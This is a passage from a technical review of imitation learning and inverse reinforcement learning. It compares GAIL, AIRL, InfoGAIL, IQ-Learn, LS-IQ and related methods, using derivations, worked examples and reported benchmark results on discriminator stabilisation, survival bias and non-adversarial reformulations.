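and the quantity under the root is the usual objective of the method of moments. A neural network removes the restriction to a fixed list. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) describes the discriminator as an adaptive test function that searches for the features that best separate real from simulated data.

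*An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (2020) uses an economic model as the generator and a classifier, usually a neural network, as the discriminator, and applies the method to study why elderly people save. According to Rawat and Rust's summary of the theory, with a logistic discriminator and enough data, the method is equivalent to matching simulated moments with the best possible weights. The estimates are asymptotically as precise as possible if the economic model is correct, and still converge at the usual rate if it is wrong. Rawat and Rust conclude that this explains why adversarial IRL scales to problems with many variables.

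However, the theory describes the game's solution but doesn't guarantee that alternating updates to two neural networks will reach it. Fast convergence also doesn't help if the policy can't match the expert and its best available fit covers only part of the expert's behaviour.

### Keeping the reward informative

A saturated discriminator gives every policy step nearly the same reward. Many remedies limit how steeply the discriminator's raw output $T$ can change, where $D=1/(1+e^{-T})$. Suppose the expert drives at position 3, the policy drives near 0 and $T(x)=k(x-1.5)$. The table gives GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$.

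| Policy's position | Steep discriminator, $k=20$ | Gentle discriminator, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.47 |

The steep discriminator barely rewards the policy for moving towards the expert. In AIRL, the reward is $T$ itself, so a steep discriminator instead produces very large penalties (−30, −20 and −10 here).

A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

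$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}T(\hat x)\rVert-1\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat x$ is typically a random point on the line between an expert step and a policy step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the slope at those points towards 1. *Spectral normalisation* divides each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, so that no matrix can increase the distance between two inputs. With the usual activation functions, this limits the network's slope everywhere.

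A *Wasserstein loss* makes the slope limit part of the objective. The discriminator maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[T]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[T]$ over functions $T$ with slope at most 1. The maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the policy's samples would have to move to match the expert's. If the expert is always at 3 and the policy always at 0, the distance is 3, and it falls to 2 when the policy moves to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until the two overlap.

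Saturation may explain why the least-squares loss did worse than the Wasserstein loss on three of Solo 8's four motions. A least-squares discriminator learns to output one fixed number for expert steps and another for policy steps, so its output becomes flat once it succeeds.

The Wasserstein loss made less difference in a driving experiment from "InfoGAIL". Li and colleagues measured how far a simulated car travelled. Their full method averaged 1,227 with the Wasserstein loss and 1,178 with the ordinary one, while plain GAIL averaged 914 and the human driver 1,204. The full method also rewarded speed directly, which helped it beat the human. Distance travelled doesn't show whether the policy kept all the driver's behaviours.

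### Hiding irrelevant cues

An *information bottleneck* converts the discriminator's input into a noisy code and limits how much information the code carries. It is meant to make the discriminator discard incidental detail, but it keeps whatever is most useful for classification, which may be an irrelevant cue. If the drivers' GPS units rounded every position and the policy's simulator didn't, a single bit would identify the source perfectly. A bottleneck reduces saturation more reliably than it removes such cues, because when the two sources are equally common, a discriminator can't classify every input with certainty from a code that carries less than one bit.

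The alternative is to remove the cue from the input, as the Solo 8 researchers did when they hid the robot's joint angles. Orsini and colleagues found that hiding the actions from the discriminator improved results on human demonstrations, but including them usually helped when the demonstrations came from another trained policy. They suspect that timing explains the difference, because their policies had to repeat the human movements at a different speed. However, somebody has to know that an input is irrelevant before removing it, so this remedy weakens the claim that the discriminator needs no guidance.

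### Replaying old behaviour

Training the discriminator on samples from earlier policies as well as the current one can reduce mode cycling. Suppose that, at the fork where drivers split evenly, the policy goes only left in one round and only right in the next. A discriminator trained on both rounds outputs 0.5 for each road, so it no longer sends the policy back to the left.

But at that point the policy still uses only one road. Training has made the whole collection of past trips match the drivers' trips, and the collection can stay balanced while the current policy keeps alternating between roads. Choosing a saved policy at random for each trip would reproduce the drivers' behaviour, but the latest policy alone might not.

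Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, acknowledge that replay changes the target in this way. Importance weights could correct this, but the group omitted them because the algorithm worked well without them. They used replay mainly for efficiency, and their method needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment on average. In the InfoGAIL driving experiment, removing replay reduced the average distance from 1,227 to 1,031, a drop that Li and colleagues attribute to noisier gradients. Neither group measured whether replay reduced cycling.

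### Linking behaviour to a latent code

InfoGAIL addresses dropped modes by giving the policy an extra input $c$, called a latent code. The algorithm draws $c$ at random from a fixed distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each trip, and a third network, $Q$, tries to infer the code from the resulting behaviour. With $D$ as the probability that a step came from the expert, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda_1L_I(\pi,Q)-\lambda_2H(\pi),$$

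$$L_I(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c\mid\tau)]+H(c)\;\le\;I(c;\tau).$$

The mutual information $I(c;\tau)$ measures how much a trip $\tau$ reveals about its code. Computing it exactly is hard, so the algorithm maximises the lower bound $L_I$. In practice, $Q$ takes single steps as input instead of whole trips, to save computation.

Suppose there are two equally likely codes. If both lead the policy to overtake on the left in the same way, $Q$ can do no better than assign each code a probability of 0.5, and $L_I=\log 0.5+\log 2=0$. If one code leads to overtaking on the left and the other on the right, $Q$ can identify the code every time, and $L_I$ reaches its maximum of $\log 2\approx0.69$. The discriminator penalises unrealistic differences, so the policy can do well on both terms by producing both demonstrated manoeuvres.

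In Li and colleagues' experiment with three kinds of circular path, InfoGAIL reproduced all three. The GAIL baseline failed, although it had the same network and latent code. It had no reward for using the code, so the mutual-information term probably made the difference. In the overtaking task, InfoGAIL learned clearly separate left and right manoeuvres, with a few exceptions. Hausman and colleagues used a similar term to recover lost Reacher targets.

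However, the term rewards any recognisable difference. A policy could overtake on the left with both codes, leaving a slightly different gap for each, and $L_I$ would still reach 0.69. Two codes also can't guarantee that the policy learns three behaviours, and InfoGAIL assumes that researchers know the proportions $p(c)$ before training. For tasks that vary within a single demonstration, *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) uses codes that represent successive sub-tasks.

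### Survival bias

Kostrikov and colleagues found that even an ideal discriminator can produce a biased reward. Adversarial methods usually give no reward after an episode ends. If the reward for each step is always positive, as with GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$, the policy can gain by prolonging the episode. If it is always negative, as with $\log D$, the policy can gain by ending it early. The formula determines the sign, so the bias exists whatever the expert did.

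The example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the policy goes back to state 1 once before reaching the goal.

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of policy's steps | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 → 1 | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → goal | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 1.10 |

With a discount of 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the route with the loop. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help, because the step from 1 to 2 still makes up half of the policy's steps however many loops it makes, so $D$ stays at 0.5 and each loop earns another 0.69. This is an exception to the claim that a trick stops earning reward once it becomes common.

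AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, and with an ideal discriminator it heavily penalises the step back to state 1. But early in training the discriminator correctly classifies most of the policy's steps, so the rewards are mostly negative and the policy learns to end episodes quickly. The unknown constant in AIRL's recovered reward can create the same kind of bias.

Survival bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step. The policy used no demonstrations, yet it earned a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning.

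To correct the bias, they let the discriminator judge the end of an episode too. After its last step, each episode enters an artificial *absorbing state* $s_a$, which an extra input marks and which the agent can never leave. The discriminator sees this state in both the expert's and the policy's data and learns a reward $r_a$ for it. The agent collects $r_a$ at every later step, so the return from the last step, $T$, becomes

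$$R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots)\,r_a=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_a.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the learned reward for the absorbing state is multiplied by 99, so ending an episode can greatly raise or lower the return. Kostrikov's team tested their method on a simulated robot arm that had to complete tasks quickly. With an always-positive reward and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while their method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

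### Damping the oscillations

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) showed that GAIL's entropy bonus moves it away from the expert even with unlimited data. When the policy matches the expert and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, all actions earn the same reward, so only the entropy bonus affects the policy, and it makes the policy more random. In the one-state example where the expert chooses two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, an entropy weight of 0.1 moves the solution to about 0.67 and 0.33. Basic AIRL doesn't have this problem, because its reward already includes the entropy term and is zero for every action at the solution. Adding another entropy bonus, as Fu and colleagues did on several tasks, would cause the same drift.

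Luo's group used control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system towards a target, to design corrections for both models. They proved that training converges if it starts close enough to the expert, but only in a simplified setting with one-step trajectories. The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which are unknown, so the practical version corrects only the discriminator. It subtracts

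$$\frac{k}{2}\Big(D(s,a)-\frac12\Big)^2$$

from the discriminator's objective. This version has no convergence guarantee and leaves the entropy drift in place. It still helped in experiments, where the table gives average returns and standard deviations.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | GAIL with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2408 | 2087 ± 187 | 2411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3465 | 3293 ± 239 | 3435 ± 50 |
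| Hopper | 2631 | 2579 ± 85 | 2636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker | 2631 | 2589 ± 121 | 2633 ± 12 |

Average returns changed little on most tasks, but results varied much less. When Luo's group added the penalty to Kostrikov's method, the method converged five times as fast on Hopper, and its oscillations on Ant shrank by a factor of about ten. The distance between the policy's states and the expert's, which measures imitation better than return does, more than halved on all five tasks tested.

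AIRL without the penalty scored only −121 on Ant in the same comparison. The penalty might not suit AIRL, because $D=0.5$ means $f$ equals the current policy's log-probability of the action. Before the policy matches the expert, the penalty would therefore push the learned reward towards favouring what the policy already does.

### Results from half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks to find out which design choices matter. They varied more than 50 settings, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties did only slightly worse, as did two standard techniques from supervised learning, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) and weight decay (which keeps the network's weights small). On the four easiest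 tasks, agents achieved excellent results without explicit regularisation.

Keeping as many old policy samples as possible for training the discriminator also worked best. Starting from a behavioural-cloning policy brought little benefit, because updates from the untrained discriminator and value network quickly made the policy worse. This weakens the case for cloning first to preserve rare behaviours, although the study measured return and not variety.

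AIRL's reward formula worked best on demonstrations from trained policies once absorbing states were in place, but GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ worked better on human demonstrations. Orsini's team suspects that the bounded divergence behind GAIL's reward helps when the policy can't match a person's behaviour exactly. The team had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

AIRL recovers a reward by supplying the policy's probability to the discriminator, but doing so significantly hurt performance. The team attributes this mainly to a conflict with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old experience. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced the feature to make rewards transferable, which the study didn't test. The settings that make imitation most efficient may be unsuitable for someone who wants to keep the reward.

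### Searching for a better reward formula

Chirra and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, proposed formulas by combining earlier ones. For each formula, the researchers trained a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

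$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1],\qquad \ell=\log\frac{d_E}{d_\pi},$$

where $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. The reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for steps that the policy takes much more often than the expert. Compared with GAIL, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. It also beat the existing formulas on other games, and on most summary measures for simulated robots, although AIRL had a slightly higher median there.

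The new formula's reward is always positive, so it favours long episodes. Chirra's group didn't fix the length of the games and believes AIRL did poorly on them because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end them early. Survival bias may explain part of the new formula's advantage over AIRL on the games, though not over GAIL, whose reward is also positive.

The new formula may also be weaker at restoring a lost behaviour. If the expert goes left or right equally often and the policy goes right on 1% of trips, the average pull towards the right is about 0.009, compared with 0.045 for AIRL. Policies trained on the new formula had lower entropy than GAIL's. Chirra's group considers this a sign of a clearer training signal, but with varied demonstrations it could also mean the policies had lost some behaviours.

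### The cost of tuning

Critics can object that every stabiliser adds settings to tune. A gradient penalty needs a strength and a target slope, replay needs a buffer size, and InfoGAIL needs a number of codes and a weight $\lambda_1$. Orsini and colleagues also found that a regulariser's effect depended strongly on the discriminator's learning rate and, in some environments, on how they normalised the inputs. Their main scores estimate what a researcher could expect after trying about 13 random configurations and picking the best by its true return. Researchers can't pick this way in a real IRL problem, because they don't know the true reward.

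Supporters can reply that good settings often carry over. Luo's penalty reduced oscillations at every strength tested, from $k=0.1$ to $k=10$. Orsini's team chose the learning rate and normalisation separately for each of their ten tasks, but found one configuration of the other settings that performed very well across all of them. Spectral normalisation, gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay also made the choice of learning rate less critical.

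Spectral normalisation was the best overall stabiliser for simulated robots, but when Chirra's group used regulariser settings from Orsini's study on three simple games, it lowered GAIL's average score from 0.85 to 0.32, where 1 is the expert's score. One could choose settings without the true reward by measuring the distance between the policy's behaviour and demonstrations held back from training, much as Chirra's group did to compare formulas. Those demonstrations would have to be varied enough for a lost behaviour to increase the distance.

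## The case for solving for reward and policy as one problem

Spectral normalisation, gradient penalties and replay are all meant to keep two models, the reward and the policy, in balance. Some researchers think one of them is unnecessary. In maximum-entropy IRL, a formula gives the best policy for any set of action values, so one can substitute the formula for the policy and train only the action values, as an ordinary optimisation problem. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned a range of imitation methods in a common setup and mainly recommended considering the non-adversarial ones.

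Some methods with that label still have a saddle point, a solution where one model maximises an objective that the other minimises. Others have no saddle point but still train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's.

### Substituting the policy out

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from a two-player form of maximum-entropy IRL:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\phi(r(s,a))]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)]-H(\pi).$$

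Both expectations are averages over occupancy measures. The concave function $\phi$ limits how much a high reward on the expert's steps can count. With $\phi(x)=x$ there is no limit. With $\phi(x)=x-x^2/(4\alpha)$, the objective contains a squared penalty on the reward and measures mismatch by the $\chi^2$ divergence, another f-divergence.

Ho and Ermon removed the reward from this kind of objective. For a fixed policy they solved for the best reward, which left a divergence that the policy has to minimise. IQ-Learn removes the policy instead. The obstacle is that finding the best policy for a given reward is a full reinforcement-learning problem. Finding the best policy for given action values $Q$ is easy, so Garg and colleagues change variables from $r$ to $Q$:

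$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$ and every $Q$ to exactly one reward, so the change loses nothing.

The next step simplifies what the policy earns. Substituting the new expression for $r$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^\pi(s)-\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V^\pi(s_0)].$$

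The second equality is a telescoping sum. As in reward shaping, the values of later states cancel, and only the value of the initial state $s_0$ survives. The objective is now

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V^\pi(s_0)].$$

The policy appears only inside $V^\pi$. If $\phi$ never decreases, a larger $V^\pi$ lowers both terms, so the policy that maximises $V^\pi$ in every state minimises the objective. Kang derives this policy by maximising $\sum_a \pi_a Q_a+H(\pi)$ subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This gives the condition $Q_a-\log\pi_a-1-\eta=0$, where $\eta$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Each probability is therefore proportional to $e^{Q_a}$, and the maximum is $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$. This is again the soft-optimal policy, or the *softmax* of $Q$.

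Putting it back leaves one function to learn and one direction to move in:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Since $\log\sum\exp$ is convex and $\phi$ is concave and non-decreasing, the whole expression is concave in $Q$, so it has no local maxima in which training could get stuck. Training also no longer requires finding a saddle point or using a classifier.

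After training, the policy is the softmax of $Q$, and the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

The objective is concave in the values of $Q$, but a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so gradient descent on the network is not guaranteed to find the optimum. The squared penalty that Garg's group mostly used also violates the condition on $\phi$, because $x-x^2/(4\alpha)$ decreases once $x$ exceeds $2\alpha$. They prove in an appendix that the solution is still unique, but the objective is no longer guaranteed to be concave everywhere.

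### One state and two actions

Take the earlier example in which the expert chooses two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and let the episode end after the choice. No state follows, so $r=Q$ and the objective is

$$0.7\,\phi(Q_1)+0.3\,\phi(Q_2)-\log\big(e^{Q_1}+e^{Q_2}\big).$$

With $\phi(x)=x$, the gradient for each action is the expert's probability of that action minus the policy's. If $Q_1=Q_2=0$ at the start, the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. With gradient steps of size 1, the probability of the first action rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.68, and approaches 0.70 without overshooting. With the squared penalty, the probability settles at a different value.

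| Penalty on the reward | $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ at the solution | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any two numbers with $Q_1-Q_2=0.85$ | 0.70 / 0.30 |
| Weak ($\alpha=10$) | 0.24 and −0.57 | 0.69 / 0.31 |
| Strong ($\alpha=1$) | 0.17 and −0.40 | 0.64 / 0.36 |

The penalty fixes the arbitrary constant in the reward but makes the policy slightly too random. The cause is the same entropy drift that Luo and colleagues found in GAIL. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the solution stays near the expert's policy but may not equal it.

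If the episode continues, the reward differs from $Q$. Suppose the first action leads to a street whose value is 1, the second leads to a street whose value is 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. If $Q_1-Q_2=0.85$, the first action's reward minus the second's is $0.85-0.9=-0.05$, so the expert prefers the first action only because of where it leads. The calculation uses the value of the next street, which depends on the dynamics. This is why Garg's group lists dependence on the dynamics as a limitation of its rewards (discussed in a later section).

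On Hopper, IQ-Learn's total reward per episode correlated at 0.99 with the true total. GAIL's reward reached 0.90 in the same test, although in theory it becomes constant once the policy matches the expert. A high correlation between episode totals is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the true reward.

### How close this is to behavioural cloning

The telescoping identity holds for any policy's occupancy measure, including the expert's. If one applies it to the last term with $\phi(x)=x$, the objective becomes

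$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[Q(s,a)-V(s)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy. That is the objective of behavioural cloning. Earlier, maximum-entropy IRL differed from cloning because the policy had to be soft-optimal for some reward. When $Q$ can be any function, every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so the requirement has no force. Whatever IQ-Learn gains over cloning has to come from the penalty in $\phi$, from the limits of the network, or from estimating the initial-state term with the policy's own experience.

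A small experiment by Garg and colleagues suggests that IQ-Learn does more than behavioural cloning, although neither uses adversarial training. Their environment has three states and lasts 100 steps. The expert's first action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the only demonstration goes to state 1. Behavioural cloning learned the wrong action in state 2 and averaged 54 out of 100. IQ-Learn, which could practise in the environment, scored 100.

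Applying a squared penalty to the policy's steps as well can have this effect. The penalty pushes the implied reward $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ towards zero, which moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma V(s')$. An action that leads back to a demonstrated state therefore gains part of that state's high value.

### Where a second model returns

The sum in $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is easy to compute for a game with a few buttons. For a robot whose actions are continuous torques, it becomes an integral that one usually can't compute. Garg's group therefore train an explicit policy, the *actor*, to approximate the softmax of $Q$, using the policy update from soft actor-critic. Training alternates between improving $Q$ for the current actor and moving the actor towards the softmax of the current $Q$.

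With an explicit actor, $Q$ maximises an objective that the actor minimises, so this is again a saddle-point problem, much like the earlier adversarial game. In the one-state example, if the actor stays at 0.5/0.5 and there is no penalty, the objective can grow without limit, gaining 0.4 each time $Q_1$ rises by 1 and $Q_2$ falls by 1. In the substituted objective, the $\log\sum\exp$ term grows at the same time and stops the rise when the policy reaches 0.7/0.3.

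Garg and colleagues defend the alternation on the grounds that the actor has a known target, the softmax of $Q$, and moves towards it at every update. A policy that follows the gradient of the shared objective can instead move away from the softmax when the reward is so high that $\phi$ is falling. They argue that their updates converge given enough steps. In training, however, estimating the initial-state value directly led to overfitting, so they used the telescoping identity with an equal mixture of policy and expert steps. They reported only the $\chi^2$ version on the harder online tasks because a Wasserstein version was harder to stabilise.

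### What LS-IQ found unstable

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) examined how IQ-Learn's working implementation differs from its theory. The theory penalises squared rewards only on the expert's steps. This was unstable in continuous action spaces, so the implementation also penalised them on the policy's steps.

The reason lies in the best reward for a given policy. Suppose a step makes up 1% of the expert's behaviour and 20% of the policy's. With a penalty of $\tfrac14r^2$ on the expert's steps alone, the best reward for that step is $2(1-0.20/0.01)=-38$, and it has no lower limit as the expert's share falls towards zero. If one adds the same penalty on the policy's steps, the best reward becomes

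$$2\,\frac{d_E-d_\pi}{d_E+d_\pi}=2\times\frac{0.01-0.20}{0.01+0.20}\approx-1.8,$$

and it can never leave the range from −2 to 2. The objective then measures a $\chi^2$ divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and policy, which is bounded.

The choice also affects mode collapse when the policy can't match the expert. In the earlier example, drivers take each of two main roads on 49.5% of trips and a back street on 1%.

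| Policy (motorway / riverside / back street) | $\chi^2$, penalty on expert's steps | $\chi^2$, penalty on both |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Broad: 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 10.6 | 0.18 |

Like reverse KL, the theoretical version of IQ-Learn strongly favours the narrow policy, but the version in the code favours the broad one. So a non-adversarial method can still favour collapse, and a change made for stability can reverse this.

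The penalty on both kinds of step also breaks the derivation. Because this penalty depends on the policy, the policy should no longer maximise just reward plus entropy, and the softmax of $Q$ is no longer the solution. If the new penalty has weight $k$, the policy should maximise $r+kr^2$ plus entropy. Al-Hafez and colleagues restore the correct update by learning a second function that predicts the future sum of squared rewards and entropy, so the method now needs two functions and an actor instead of the single function in the original argument.

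They also show that, for a fixed policy, the objective amounts to a regression that pushes the implied reward towards a fixed positive number on the expert's steps and a fixed negative number on the policy's. These numbers are +1 and −1 when a penalty constant of 1 is split equally between expert and policy steps. Apart from an entropy term, this is the loss of a least-squares discriminator. IQ-Learn therefore has no separate classifier, but $Q$ acts as one in the form used in practice.

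The penalty constant also sets the scale of $Q$, which was otherwise arbitrary. At $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1 per step have a discounted sum of at most 100, so LS-IQ can clip training targets that would otherwise explode. LS-IQ also learns a value for absorbing states. IQ-Learn assumed their reward was zero, which gave it the same survival bias as adversarial methods. *RIZE* (2025), a later imitation method, builds on the same implied reward and squared penalty.

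ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson published in 2020, shows why the softmax step matters. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* describes the method as starting from reverse KL, written as a min-max problem over the policy and a function $\nu(s,a)$. It then replaces $\nu$ with a difference of successive $Q$-values, so that the policy's term telescopes to the initial state. Training therefore needs only the demonstrations, with no new experience from the policy. But ValueDICE doesn't substitute the best policy into the objective, so the saddle point remains. Garg's group add that its gradients are biased, because the objective contains the logarithm of an average, which small-batch estimates understate on average.

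### AIRL as a non-adversarial method

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann) argues that AIRL never had a true adversary. The argument depends on how AIRL treats $\log\pi$ in the policy's reward, $f-\log\pi$. An ordinary adversarial method keeps the discriminator's output fixed while the policy learns, which for AIRL would mean freezing $\log\pi$ at the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the discriminator last saw. AIRL instead lets $\log\pi$ change with the policy, because the policy's probability is an input to the discriminator.

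In the one-state example, a policy that fully maximises the frozen rewards takes the first action every time. If $\log\pi$ instead changes with the policy, the policy maximises the average of $f$ plus its own entropy. Since $e^f$ is 0.7 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, full optimisation gives the actions those probabilities, which matches the expert's policy in one round.

To generalise this, Arenz and Neumann look for a bound on the reverse KL divergence. Write it as

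$$-\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_E)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_{\tilde\pi}(s,a)}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_{\tilde\pi}).$$

A discriminator that has compared the expert with $\tilde\pi$ supplies the ratio in the first term. The last term is awkward because it depends on how often the new policy visits each state. They replace it with the divergence between whole trajectories, which depends on the action probabilities and is at least as large. The result is a lower bound that equals the true value at $\pi=\tilde\pi$. Any policy that improves on the bound must therefore also reduce the reverse KL. Repeating the process resembles the expectation-maximisation algorithm from statistics, which also raises a lower bound in rounds. The policy's problem in each round is

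$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_{\tilde\pi}(s,a)}+\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

AIRL's $f$ approximates the first two terms, and the third is the new policy's entropy, so AIRL is an instance of the scheme. Arenz and Neumann conclude that, given a perfect ratio estimate, AIRL converges to a stationary point of the reverse KL objective under any policy improvement, however large.

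For tasks of more than one step, however, the printed objective is not a valid bound. The divergence between two trajectories is a discounted sum over their steps, but the formula above takes an average, which is smaller by a factor of $1-\gamma$. Suppose a road forks and neither branch offers further choices. The expert goes left or right equally often, the policy goes left on 90% of trips, and $\gamma=0.9$. The reverse KL is 0.37. The log ratio is about −0.59 for every step on the left road and 1.61 for every step on the right. These log ratios add up along the road, so a policy that fully maximises the objective goes right on almost every trip, and the reverse KL rises to 0.69. If the penalty for leaving $\tilde\pi$ is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, the best policy splits evenly and matches the expert in one round.

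A heavier penalty for moving away from the previous policy effectively limits the size of each update. AIRL therefore needs to change its policy in small steps on long tasks, whether or not one regards it as adversarial.

Large updates can still work in practice. Arenz and Neumann built an offline algorithm, O-NAIL, from their scheme and compared it with ValueDICE on simulated robots, initialising both with behavioural cloning. On Half-Cheetah, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy updates between changes to $Q$, while ValueDICE worked best with one. They present the comparison as showing that the scheme can work in a very different regime, not as evidence of a practical advantage.

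Viewing reward and policy as one problem changes what it means to remove the adversary, but it doesn't change AIRL's procedure, which still alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy. If the two models only appear to be opposed, their opposition can't explain all of AIRL's failures. A discriminator that estimates the ratio badly will give the policy a poor training signal under either description.

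### A discriminator that contains the next policy

Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, keep the classifier and remove the reinforcement learning. Their discriminator contains the policy that produced the latest behaviour and a new policy that is trained through classification. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that reprints the article, describes the benefit as solving the policy's problem "for free".

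The one-state case shows how this can work. AIRL's discriminator is $e^f/(e^f+\tilde\pi)$. If one requires $e^f$ to add up to one over the actions, it is itself a policy, say $\pi_{\text{new}}$, and the discriminator becomes

$$D(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)+\tilde\pi(a)}.$$

The classifier gives the best possible outputs only when $\pi_{\text{new}}$ matches the expert's 0.7/0.3. Training the classifier to its optimum therefore produces the expert's policy, which one can copy into the robot.

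With several states, the ratio for a single step also depends on how often each policy visits the state, which $\pi_{\text{new}}$ alone can't represent. A discriminator of whole trajectories avoids this problem. A trajectory's probability is a product of action and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio because they are the same for both policies. However, Fu and colleagues found overfitting with such discriminators.

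No reward model is trained against the policy, and the only optimisation is minimising the classification loss. Training still alternates, because the policy has to produce new behaviour for the next round of classification. The method also doesn't produce a separate reward. $\log\pi_{\text{new}}$ can be read as the expert's advantage, but that has all the dependence on dynamics that AIRL's state-only reward was supposed to remove. This is a substantial drawback for someone who wants IRL and not just imitation.

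### Maximising the likelihood with an explicit reward

Methods that learn only $Q$ mix the reward with the dynamics. Another group keeps a separate reward network $r_\theta$ and treats the policy as a function of it. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the soft-optimal policy for $r_\theta$. Maximum-likelihood IRL, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2022, then maximises the probability of the expert's actions:

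$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)],$$

where the expectation is now a discounted sum over steps. The gradient is the one from maximum-entropy IRL. Instead of computing $\pi_\theta$ exactly for every reward update, the algorithm makes one improvement to the policy and one gradient step on the reward, then repeats.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, summarise two results that Zeng's group proved. If the reward's step size shrinks as $N^{-\sigma}$, where $N$ is the total number of rounds and $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, the method converges at a rate of $O(N^{-1})+O(N^{-\sigma})$. The method also reaches the best possible likelihood when the reward is a linear function of features. Both results assume that the policy is computed exactly.

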